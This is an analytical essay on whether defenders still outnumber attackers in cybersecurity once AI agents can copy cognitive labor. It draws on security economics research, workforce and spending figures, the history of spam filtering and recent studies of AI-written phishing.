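# Do defenders' greater numbers still protect society when attackers can copy cognitive labor?

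## What does it mean to say that defenders outnumber attackers?

In computer security, attackers break into, damage or spy on systems without permission, and defenders work to prevent that. Attackers include government spies, criminal gangs, political activists, people who hack for the thrill, and employees with a grudge. Defenders include the security staff of banks and hospitals, companies that sell antivirus software, and programmers who repair software that millions of people use. Defenders far outnumber attackers, and many people who build or study technology find this reassuring, because if more people, money and computers go toward protecting society than harming it, a new tool that helps everyone should help defenders most.

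Artificial intelligence puts the argument in doubt because it lets a small group do far more work. Ten people used to be limited to the work of ten people, but now they can run thousands of copies of a capable AI model at once. Each copy can do cognitive labor, which is work done by thinking, such as reading code, writing messages or planning an intrusion.

### The argument from numbers

Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments scholars have made for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders. One argument for defenders is that there are more of them. Nearly everyone with a computer has to protect it or pay somebody else to, while few people attack. Lohn says this should matter because defenders can share what they learn and together make up a very large market.

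A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix it do not. Once they learn of it, they can write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, but the patch protects only the machines that have it installed. Lohn argues that when one defender discovers a flaw or a new kind of attack, the news quickly reaches the others, often with no human effort, because antivirus programs regularly download descriptions of newly found malicious files.

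Attackers unintentionally add to this shared pool. Spies like to break into other attackers' computers, so the security software on those computers is more likely than most to catch a new technique. Attackers also trade tools on forums that defenders read. An attacker who shares an exploit with friends therefore risks alerting the people who will block it, and defenders face no comparable risk when they share fixes.

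The market for protection is so large that security companies can spread the cost of an invention over many customers and must compete to improve. Lohn notes that other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same budgets, arguing that if defense costs so much, attacking must be easier. Both readings can be true, since a large budget may show that defense is hard and still buy a good deal of safety.

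Whether a side has enough people depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy attacking is relative to defending, for a given objective and a given level of investment on each side. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978 to explain when states go to war. A rule of thumb for land warfare holds that an invader needs about three times as many soldiers as the defender, so an invader that outnumbers the defender two to one should still expect to fail. In computer security, a thousand defenders per attacker is more than enough if an hour of attacking takes ten hours of defending to counter, but far too few if it takes ten thousand.

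Lohn expects AI to raise the numbers on both sides. Reliable AI could put more defenders on each target. It could also lower the skill needed to attack, which would create more attackers, and give each attacker more AI helpers. Faster programming would produce more software to attack. He thinks defenders will probably keep their advantage in sharing, with exceptions such as hardware flaws, which are hard to patch even after everyone knows about them. He does not predict which side will grow faster. CSET, his research center at Georgetown University, says in its executive summary of the work that a defensive advantage is possible but "far from guaranteed".

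### How the claim entered the debate about AI

The argument became prominent in a dispute over open-weight models, AI models whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Critics feared that attackers would download them too. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that defenders outnumber attackers. Rudyard Griffiths (2023) asked him about bad actors in an interview before a public debate on whether AI research threatens human existence. LeCun replied that people have had countermeasures against bad actors for as long as they have had technology, and that the good people, "considerably more numerous and well-funded, will have more powerful AI". He gave the example of social media companies, which already used AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

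LeCun went further in an interview with TIME in January 2024. He said society could either try to keep the technology secret or open it up so widely that progress is fast and the bad guys always trail behind. He preferred the second, describing it as "my good AI against your bad AI", and compared it to the way societies have police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would hold if AI were freely available. LeCun answered that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. When asked whether that was going well, he said he considered guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That doesn't answer the objection, because police prevail partly through their numbers but also because the law restricts what everyone else may carry and do, and comparing the numbers of defenders and attackers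 doesn't account for those restrictions.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more exact version of the argument in his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors with less, as long as everyone has models of a similar generation. His version compares the two sides by computing power, and it depends on their models being of roughly equal quality.

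Meta's position has since shifted and shifted back. In July 2025 Zuckerberg promised in another letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year later he was campaigning for openness again, asking for lower American barriers to open-weight models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). That October the company released a model for coding and long tasks that runs on a high-end desktop computer, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

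LeCun has left Meta and still defends open models, but on other grounds. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the dangers of misuse "very widely overstated" and compared restrictions on AI to restrictions on the printing press in the fifteenth century. Someone could accept both points without having a view on who would win a contest between good and bad AI.

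Some of the people closest to the problem say that attackers often outnumber defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes defenders as "often outnumbered and under-resourced". OpenAI's open letter from the following summer, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, also describes defenders as short of resources, especially at hospitals, water utilities and similar organizations. But it relies on the sharing argument too, since it urges organizations to share tools and verified fixes so that one organization's work can protect many.

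### Four things one could count

LeCun and OpenAI may not be contradicting each other, because they may be counting different resources. A defender-to-attacker ratio is the amount of a resource that defenders have for each unit that attackers have, so it means little unless the resource is specified. People who say that defenders outnumber attackers usually mean some mixture of people, money, computing power, and effort that reaches a particular target in time.

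Even counting people is hard, because many of those who need protection do not provide it. Lohn points out that a company may buy antivirus software from one firm and protection against floods of hostile traffic from another, and do little defending of its own. A hospital clerk with a password belongs to the "nearly everyone" who needs defense, but she is not one of the far smaller number of people who search for flaws.

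Defenders' spending is easier to add up than attackers', because attackers do not publish accounts. Lohn mentions earlier work of his in which cost estimates for offensive operations differed by a factor of a million. With that much uncertainty about attackers' costs, any ratio of defensive to offensive spending is a rough guess.

In his letter, Zuckerberg compares the two sides by computing power. The law-abiding world must have an enormous lead in it, since companies and governments own nearly all the large data centers. But most of those machines are used for other work, such as answering customers' questions or training the next model. They don't protect hospitals until someone decides to use them for that and pays for it.

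A victim cares about the defensive effort that reaches it in time, which can be tiny even when the total is huge. Jason Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, distinguishes five levels for comparing offense and defense, from a single computer up to all attackers and all defenders everywhere. One intermediate level pairs a specific attacker with a specific defender. When the Russian military hacking group Sandworm disrupted part of Ukraine's electricity grid, he notes, the contest at that level involved only Sandworm and one regional power company.

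The ratio of defenders to attackers can differ greatly between the whole system and a single target. Suppose 10,000 organizations employ one defender each and there are ten attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers 1,000 to 1 across the system, but if all ten attackers pick the same organization, they outnumber its defender 10 to 1. LeCun's "considerably more numerous" fits the system-wide ratio, while OpenAI's "outnumbered" fits the ratio at the targeted organization.

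Sharing is supposed to close that gap by bringing the work of the other 9,999 defenders to the one under attack. Healey doubts that it has done so often enough. He thinks attackers have held the advantage across the whole system for decades, despite trillions of dollars spent on security. In his view, each dollar of defense has to defeat hundreds, thousands or millions of attacks, because defenders can't win by matching attackers dollar for dollar or hour for hour. That happens only when one piece of work protects many machines, as when Microsoft sends a repair to its users through Windows Update. Healey was writing during the emergency over log4j, a vulnerability that affected hundreds of millions of devices. He wrote that rich organizations might find and patch every copy of the faulty software, but not the hundreds or thousands of suppliers and customers they depend on.

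### What changes when labor can be copied

Attackers were copying things long before modern AI. Resending a spam message costs almost nothing, and Lohn observes that attackers could automate even the earliest cyberattacks and repeat them on a large scale. But they were copying a finished product, and every copy did much the same thing wherever it landed. Lohn gives the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Self-spreading ransomware locks whatever it reaches, or at best follows a crude rule, such as sparing any computer with a Russian keyboard setting.

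Adapting an attack to a new target still required human judgment. Someone had to study the victim's systems, notice what was unusual about them and try something else when the first attempt failed. A skilled attacker could do that for only a few targets at a time, so a gang that wanted to attack more targets had to find, train, pay and trust additional skilled people.

An AI agent is an AI copy that uses software tools and carries out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Agents do some of that adapting, and a group that has one agent can have a thousand if it can afford to run them. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* warns, "Fleets of agents multiply the scale of attacks." Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and companies that rent out models generally charge by the token. Someone who runs an open-weight model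 pays for hardware and electricity instead. Either way, the workforce is limited by money and computing power, and no longer by recruitment.

Defenders can buy the same labor. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recounts asking an AI agent to check his personal website. The agent found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, though he says many were probably harmless on their own. This is one anecdote from a man whose company sells the product, but it illustrates how copied labor can supply defense where there was none. A count of security professionals would not include this defense, because nobody would have hired one to inspect a simple personal site.

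To see how this affects the ratio of workers, we can return to the ten attackers and 10,000 defenders and count each person and each agent as one worker.

| Agents per attacker | Agents per defender | Attacking workers | Defending workers | Defenders per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10,010 | 10,000 | about 1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,010 | 110,000 | about 11 to 1 |
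| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,010 | 10,010,000 | 1,000 to 1 |

If only the attackers use agents, a lead of a thousand to one disappears. If every defender uses as many agents as each attacker, the full lead returns, but if each defender uses only ten, about a hundredth of it does. Even with the full recovery in the last row, a defender who faces all ten attackers alone is still outnumbered ten to one, with 1,001 workers on her side against 10,010.

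Once agents do most of the work, the number of people on each side matters little. Ten attackers who can pay for as many agents as 10,000 defenders can are equal to them by this count. The relevant claim is then Zuckerberg's, that good people have more computing power, rather than that they are more numerous. It also matters how much of that computing power they will use for defense.

This arithmetic assumes that the number of workers decides the outcome, which may be false. Lohn imagines a strong defending agent that finds and closes a million weaknesses, and a weaker attacking agent that finds only a thousand. Whether this thousandfold lead protects the defender depends on which weaknesses each agent finds. If both search at random in a large enough pool, the attacker may well find one that the defender missed, and one can be enough. If the stronger agent instead finds everything the weaker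 one can, all of the attacker's discoveries are useless.

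## How many people are on each side, and do their efforts add up?

The example of ten attackers and 10,000 defenders used invented numbers. Real figures for defenders, which come from surveys and market research, are in the millions of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. Figures for attackers are mostly guesswork.

### Counting defenders

In *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024), ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, estimated that 5.5 million people work in the field worldwide, including 1.3 million in the United States. But the 18 countries in its table account for all 5.5 million, and they don't include China or India, so the true total must be higher.

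The count may also include many people who spend only part of their working time on security. The people ISC2 surveyed in 2021 spent at least a quarter of their working time on it, according to Security Magazine's *Closing the cybersecurity workforce gap* (2021). If the count uses the same threshold, 5.5 million people could amount to as few as 1.4 million full-time defenders.

ISC2 also used to publish a "workforce gap", the number of professionals that respondents said their organizations needed minus the number available. In 2024 the gap was 4.8 million. China and India made up about two thirds of it, even though the headcount left them out. A year later ISC2 dropped the estimate. Respondents to ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), an online survey of 16,029 people, considered missing skills a more pressing problem than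 missing staff. This is a reason to be careful with any headcount, which counts a beginner the same as an expert.

Hiring has slowed since then, at least in the United States. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 American job postings in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. These are advertisements, so the number of people employed may not have fallen.

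Spending on information security is still growing. The market research firm Gartner (2025) projected that customers worldwide would spend $213 billion in 2025, up from $193 billion in 2024. Its more recent forecast, reported by the Software Strategies Blog, is $247.5 billion for 2026 and $276.1 billion for 2027.

### Counting attackers

Nobody has a comparable count of attackers. Governments keep the size of their hacking units secret, and criminals hide from the police. Leaked files and indictments can reveal who worked for one ransomware gang, but they don't show how many other gangs exist.

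Deciding whom to count would be hard even with perfect information. Christopher Wray, then the director of the FBI, told Congress in *Federal Bureau of Investigation Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) that some criminals sell their services to governments and some government hackers commit crimes on the side. Adding the number of government hackers to the number of criminals would therefore count some people twice. Wray also said that criminals can now easily rent sophisticated tools. It is unclear whether someone who rents a tool should count as much as the person who built it.

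Malone (2012), in *Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tried to estimate the number of attackers. He multiplied a security company's figure of 82 targeted attacks on companies per day by the 5.7 million firms in the United States, which gave 470 million attacks a day. Then he measured how long a computer takes to check internet addresses for openings. At about 79 seconds for ten addresses, one attacker could check roughly 3,700 in an eight-hour day or 11,000 in 24 hours. Dividing the attacks by those rates gave him between 43,000 and 128,000 attackers.

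The multiplication looks like a mistake, because the 82 attacks appear to be the total for all companies, not the number per company. But using 82 as the total doesn't produce a credible headcount either. The method would then imply a single attacker, who could check 82 addresses in about eleven minutes at Malone's rates, even though breaking into a company takes much longer than checking an address.

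Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that there are far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies, though they don't give a number. Turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, according to earlier research they cite, and people who did this work stayed current for only about three years. The ransomware gang Conti listed open jobs that required considerable knowledge and training. Well-paid software jobs also attract many people who could otherwise become criminals.

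Much of their case is indirect, though. They infer a shortage of attackers partly from the many badly protected companies that nobody has attacked. But those companies may have escaped because robbing them wouldn't be profitable, which Murphy and Stone also believe. In that case, there could be plenty of attackers with spare time.

### Fifty Chinese hackers for each FBI specialist

In the same testimony, from April 2024, Wray said that if all of the FBI's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber them "at least 50 to 1". He had used the same ratio a year earlier while asking for 192 more cyber positions, according to The Record's *China’s hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff ‘at least 50 to 1’*.

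Outsiders can't check the ratio, because Wray gave no figure for either side. The FBI's *FY 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) asks for $7 million more for cyber work and puts the details in a classified addendum. A director asking for money also has an incentive to pick the most alarming comparison. Still, the ratio and ISC2's figure in the millions could both be accurate.

The budget request covers 13,623 special agents and 3,337 intelligence analysts for the entire bureau. If all 16,960 of them worked on cyber cases, fifty hackers for each would make about 850,000, still fewer than the 1.3 million security workers ISC2 counted in the United States. Since most FBI agents work on other crimes, a ratio of 50 to 1 implies far fewer hackers. Hackers can therefore outnumber the FBI's cyber specialists and still be fewer than American security workers.

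Those security workers can't replace the FBI's specialists. In January 2024 the bureau announced that it had shut down a network of hundreds of routers that a Chinese state-sponsored group had taken over to hide its preparations for attacks on American infrastructure. A hospital's security staff could not have done this, because it required a court's permission to act on other people's equipment. FBI agents also don't install patches at hospitals. A combined total can therefore look sufficient even when one of the two groups is badly short of people.

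### What Malone's cost ratios measure

Malone mainly wanted to compare what attackers and defenders spend. He added up the prices of equipment, software and staff for a cheap and an expensive version of each. The cheap attacker spent $27,070 a year and the cheap defender $35,625, or $1.32 of defense for each dollar of attack. The ratio was $2.62 to $1 for the expensive pair, and $131 to $1 when he extended the comparison to all attackers and all American firms.

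Nearly all of the jump from about $2 to $131 comes from the number of firms. Malone's model has 5.7 million firms and an average of about 86,000 attackers, so there are 67 firms for each attacker. Each firm spends roughly twice as much as an attacker, and 67 times two is close to 131. If there were half as many attackers, the figure would double to $262, although defending a firm would be no harder.

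The ratio therefore supports neither of the readings of large defense budgets that Lohn described. It doesn't show that attacking is easier, because a firm's defenses work against many attackers at once, so stopping one dollar's worth of attack doesn't cost $131. It also doesn't show that defenders are strong, because one firm's firewall usually doesn't protect the other 66.

The dollar amounts are also shaky, as Malone acknowledges. His model implies that American firms spent about $1.7 trillion a year on security, eight times what Gartner projected for the whole world in 2025. He assumed that criminals earn as much as American technology workers, and noted that many small companies have no security beyond antivirus software.

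Malone's two case studies gave very different ratios. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of its government, banks and newspapers with traffic for weeks and disabled many. Malone estimated that the attack cost $72,000, based on rental prices for networks of hijacked computers. He had no figures for Estonia's security spending, so he assumed its government spent the same share of its budget on security as the American government did. With estimates for two banks and three news organizations added, defensive spending came to $30.5 million, or $424 for each dollar spent on the attack.

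That calculation compares about a month of attacks with a year of security spending, much of which must have gone toward other threats. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the defenders outspent the attackers by hundreds to one and still did not keep the websites running. Malone's ratio for Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear equipment, was only $7 to $1. With results as far apart as 7 and 424, a single figure for the cost of defense relative to attack makes little sense.

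### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Whether the work of 67 firms adds up depends on the task. In a 1983 article on public goods, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine to protect a group. Hal Varian, another economist, later applied them to the reliability of computer systems.

In a total-effort problem, protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Searching a large program for flaws roughly fits this description, because each additional hour covers more of the code. Reporting spam does too, because each report improves the filter everyone uses. More defenders therefore mean more protection, although the gain shrinks if they repeat one another's work.

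With best shot, only the most successful effort matters, because everybody can use the result. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of missile batteries around a city, where one hit is enough to destroy the incoming missile. In computer security, one good patch can serve every user of a program. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a database program, and got it fixed before the software's release. Other SQLite users were safer without doing anything. A large number of defenders helps because at least one is then more likely to succeed.

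In a weakest-link problem, a group is only as safe as its least protected member. Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the seawall on his own land, so the sea comes in over the lowest section. A computer network has the same problem if one stolen password opens files the whole company shares. Wray told Congress about attackers who reach scores of victims by breaking into a single supplier.

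Suppose that each of n organizations keeps attackers out with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that one breach harms them all. The group is safe only if every organization keeps attackers out, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. Suppose instead that each organization has an independent 1% chance of finding a solution that protects everyone. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

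| Number of organizations | Weakest link: all keep attackers out | Best shot: at least one finds the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Going from one organization to 100 raises the chance of a best-shot success from 1% to 63%, but it lowers weakest-link safety from 99% to 37%. Safety falls even though all 100 are equally careful, because each new organization brings another way in along with its own defenders. To get the group back to 99%, each organization would have to fail only once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 100. Adding more organizations can't achieve that, but extra staff can help if they go to the organizations that need them.

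The claim that defenders outnumber attackers is based on the fact that nearly everyone with a computer has to protect it. Where one breach harms everybody, each additional defender counted this way also gives attackers another place to try.

The example assumes that organizations fail independently and that a breach of one harms them all, and both assumptions are often false. Organizations that use the same software tend to fail together, which makes it more likely that all of them are safe on a given day, but also more likely that many are breached at once. Many breaches also harm mainly the victim. If a thief who breaks into one of the 100 organizations can't reach the others, the group should expect one break-in, and the other 99 members will be fine. The weakest-link model fits shared networks and common suppliers, but not every computer crime.

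Protecting people from a single flaw can involve all three kinds of effort. Finding the flaw is mostly total effort, writing the patch is best shot, and installing it on every machine in a connected network is weakest link. Having more defenders helps a great deal with finding the flaw and writing the patch, but one administrator who never installs it can leave everyone on the network exposed.

Varian also examined who has a reason to do the work. When protection depends on total effort, the party that gains the most relative to its costs does the work, and the others can benefit without contributing. When protection depends on the weakest link, the party that gains the least relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, since nobody benefits from building their part of the wall higher than the lowest part.

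### Trailing-edge organizations

Murphy and Stone focus on the organizations with the weakest defenses, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". These rely heavily on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% required proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

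Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a reasonable risk while skilled attackers were too scarce to bother with most companies. They argue that AI will change that by making each additional attack cheaper and letting attackers find and exploit flaws sooner. Even a company that caught up with today's best defenders would then be too slow. They expect AI to help these companies' defenses much less in the near future, and think many will invest only after suffering serious damage.

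ISC2's 2025 survey offers some evidence that defenders are slow to adopt AI. Only 28% of respondents had AI security tools in regular operation, and another 19% were testing them. The survey covered people responsible for security at their workplaces, so it excluded organizations where nobody has that job, and adoption there is probably lower. The tools seem worth having, since 63% of the teams using them reported a significant gain in productivity.

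The survey's evidence about attacks is weaker. Seventy percent of respondents at small organizations had experienced at least one AI-related security event in the past year, compared with 52% at the largest. That fits the prediction that AI exposes poorly defended organizations first. But ISC2's list of events includes data leaks and thefts of a company's own AI models, as well as attacks carried out with AI. The only security employee at a small firm also hears about everything that goes wrong there, while a specialist at a huge company may see only a small part.

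AI also protects many small organizations that haven't adopted it themselves. A firm that keeps its email and files with Google benefits from Google's defenses, including fixes for flaws that Google's AI finds. Murphy and Stone accept this but point out that such customers often run enough of their own software to need their own defenses too. Their argument is strongest for companies that have old or custom-built software with no supplier to fix it, or that take months to install available fixes. It is much weaker for a firm that rents everything from a large provider.

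AI agents have become far more capable since ISC2 ran its survey in the summer of 2025. An agent like the one that repaired Greg Brockman's website could now inspect the systems of a company with no security staff. But someone at the company still has to decide to run it, pay for it and let it change software the business depends on. Managers who neglect security because they don't expect an attack have little reason to change when tools get cheaper, and attackers can use AI in the meantime.

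## How was spam contained when sending it cost almost nothing?

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or to trick the reader. It was the earliest large case of attackers who could copy their output almost for free. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites a going rate of a little under $80 for delivering a million messages. By 2008 spammers were sending roughly 120 billion messages a day. Industry estimates put spam at more than 80% of all email in 2006 and close to 90% around 2010. More recent estimates put it at a little under half, and filters hide most of it.

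A few operations sent much of this spam. In 2010, a single botnet, a network of computers that criminals have secretly taken over, sent a third of it (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*). Recipients vastly outnumbered spammers, but this didn't reduce the spam while each recipient could only delete messages one at a time. Email stayed usable because defenders also found ways to copy their work.

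### Blocklists, word counts and signatures

One early defense was the blocklist, a shared list of computers that have sent spam. The people who run a blocklist set up email addresses that belong to nobody, so any message that arrives there is almost certainly spam. They add the sending computer to the list, and mail servers around the world check the list before accepting a message. The Composite Blocking List held between four and six million internet addresses in 2008. Kanich and colleagues found that most mail domains accepted less spam from a computer after it appeared on that list, but many small domains seemed to have no effective protection.

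Spammers responded by sending through botnets, which gave them a supply of computers that weren't on any blocklist yet. So defenders also had to examine the messages themselves.

A Bayesian filter does this by counting how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose half of all email is spam. The word "pills" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, so a message containing it is 20 times as likely to be spam as not, a probability of 95%. The word "discount" appears in 30% of spam and 6% of legitimate messages, which gives odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. If a message contains both words, the filter multiplies the odds:

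20 × 5 = 100 to 1, or a 99% probability of spam.

Together the two words are nearly conclusive, though neither is alone. The multiplication assumes that the words occur independently within spam and within legitimate mail, which isn't quite true. People who advertise pills often mention discounts, so the real probability of spam is probably somewhat lower. Words can also count in a message's favor. If a colleague's name appears in 10% of your legitimate mail and only 0.1% of spam, its presence divides the odds of spam by 100, which brings them back to even for this message.

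Spammers began varying the wording of each message automatically. Kanich and colleagues write that filters also pushed them to send more messages, because a spammer who loses half of them can make up for it by sending twice as many.

Sender authentication addresses forgery. The owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and those servers add a digital signature that the recipient's mail system can check. A message with a forged bank address then fails the check. This makes it harder for spammers to exploit someone else's good reputation, but it doesn't prove that a sender is honest, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it properly.

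These defenses became much stronger once a few companies handled mail for hundreds of millions of people. When one user takes a few seconds to mark a message as spam, the provider's computers can use that judgment to move similar messages out of everyone else's inbox.

Kanich and colleagues measured how well spam filtering worked by having a botnet send its spam to their own test accounts. In a campaign advertising medicines, about one message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and one in 58,000 a Yahoo inbox, while none reached a Hotmail inbox. A commercial filtering device at the researchers' university department, with settings slightly more permissive than the default, let through about one in 760. The researchers point out that one campaign isn't enough to rank the services, but all three big providers kept nearly all of the spam out of inboxes. Google now says that Gmail blocks more than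 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software.

### 28 sales from 350 million messages

The test accounts were part of a larger experiment to find out whether spam makes money. The only sure way to learn how many people buy from spam is to send some. Doing that themselves would have been unethical, so Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a large botnet that was already sending it. Storm's owners passed instructions through intermediate computers, and the researchers ran eight of these. They changed the links in the outgoing messages so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. The copy recorded attempts to buy but took no payment details.

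The medicine campaign ran for 26 days, with these results:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or just under $100 each. There was one order for every 12.4 million messages. At nearly $80 per million, delivering that many messages would cost almost $1,000, about ten times the revenue from one order.

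Filters were only one reason spam led to few sales. Some messages went to addresses that didn't exist, and many people who saw an advertisement ignored it. The researchers couldn't measure how many messages reached inboxes across all providers. Still, the success rates at each stage multiply, so if a filter stops 90% of the messages that would otherwise arrive, a spammer has to send ten times as many to make each sale.

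Storm's owners kept sending anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that the owners were advertising their own pharmacy business through their own botnet, so they didn't pay the market price for delivery. Their main expense would then have been roughly the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, and scaling up gave estimated revenue of about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if the campaign never stopped. They warn against applying their sales rate to other campaigns, and 28 purchases are too few for a precise estimate. But they concluded that profits may have been thin enough for new defenses to hurt the business.

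### McColo and the three banks

Spammers could copy messages cheaply, but they also needed things that were harder to copy, such as reliable hosting for the computers that controlled their botnets. Many botnet owners had apparently kept these computers at McColo, a hosting firm in San Francisco. In November 2008 a Washington Post journalist persuaded McColo's internet providers to disconnect it, and spam volume worldwide fell by almost 70% (Moore, Clayton and Anderson, *The Economics of Online Crime*, 2009).

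One journalist and a few network companies had done more to reduce spam in a day than millions of people deleting messages. But within months spam was back near its earlier volume, because the botnet owners had lost only their hosting provider and could find another.

Moore and colleagues describe the same problem with phishing, in which criminals impersonate a bank or another trusted organization to obtain passwords or money. One gang registered its fake websites under Hong Kong's domain in March 2007. After the authorities there learned to remove the sites quickly, the gang moved to China's domain in May. Hong Kong's success did not protect people in China. In both places, the sites survived much longer in the first months than later, because each authority had to learn for itself how to deal with the gang.

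Payment was harder to replace. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced spam from the message to the payment. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, focusing on medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised shops. They explain that most spammers worked on commission for larger businesses that ran the shops and arranged payment. Many apparently separate spammers therefore depended on the same bank accounts.

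The researchers could identify the bank that received the money for 76 purchases, and they found only 13 banks in total. When they weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, three banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis handled payments for over 95% of the goods.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single registrar, a company that sells website names, had sold nearly 40% of the names in the spam that Levchenko and colleagues studied. But spammers could buy new names in bulk for under a dollar each, and could choose among thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. A new merchant account, which lets a shop accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers could not find anyone offering one in less than five days. They proposed that American banks refuse card payments to a list of banks that served spammers, and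 that the list be updated through test purchases. Defenders could do this faster than sellers could find new banks, which the researchers call "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community".

The researchers placed more orders over the next four months. Many shops had changed banks, but nearly always to another on the original list, and only one new bank appeared. This supports the claim that few banks were willing to serve these shops, although the researchers hadn't tested what would happen if the banks closed the accounts. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing them would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before. Closing accounts also would not stop criminals who steal passwords, because they don't need a merchant account to do it.

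### A hundred dollars of harm for each dollar earned

Spam remained expensive for society even as filters improved. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that it cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is around $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue, and the true ratio must be higher because the cost estimate covers only the United States. Rao and Reiley also say that the cost would have been much higher if companies hadn't invested in anti-spam technology.

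Anderson and colleagues reported that the botnet behind a third of 2010's spam earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. That is about $370 of defense per dollar the botnet earned, but the spending was meant to stop all spam, and this botnet sent only a third of it. If the rest earned money at the same rate, defenders spent about $120 for every dollar spammers earned.

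Like Malone's ratios of defensive to offensive spending, these figures don't show who won. The defenders kept email usable and made spam a small business, but at a cost far greater than the spammers' gains. Anderson and colleagues consider this an inefficient way to fight crime, and argue for spending less on protection such as antivirus software and firewalls and more on finding and arresting criminals. Because so few people sent so much of the spam, a handful of arrests could have replaced a lot of filtering. A billion email users could help improve filters, but arrests required governments to cooperate, since the criminals and their victims were usually in different countries. Anderson and colleagues say Russia had not cooperated enough.

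The defenders' numbers therefore mattered mainly because a few providers could combine millions of users' reports and share the result automatically. The same number of people with separate, untrained filters would have had far less protection. Filtering also worked because spammers had to send huge numbers of similar messages, so reports from the first recipients could protect the rest. Occasional failures did little harm, since a medicine advertisement that reaches an inbox usually wastes a few seconds. But a message that persuades an accountant to wire money to a thief can do serious damage even if it is the only one that gets through.

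### AI-written spam and phishing

Attackers now use language models to write much of their email. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of the spam in their data. For business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, the figure was at least 14%. Both numbers are uncertain because the data came from one company and the researchers used software to detect AI-written messages.

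The attackers mostly used AI to correct spelling and grammar rather than to change their strategy, the lead author told Columbia Engineering. They also seemed to be testing which wordings got past filters and attracted more clicks, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The share of spam written by AI is a poor guide to how much harm AI adds, because a spammer who uses a model to fix his grammar counts the same as one who uses it to research each victim.

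Researching victims is the more worrying use. Spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a message to one person, used to require someone to research the target and write a plausible message. Two trials sent phishing messages to volunteers and compared how many clicked on the links. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) had 112 participants and used messages that people wrote using established rules for persuasion. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) used messages by human experts, and had the AI do the research as well as the writing.

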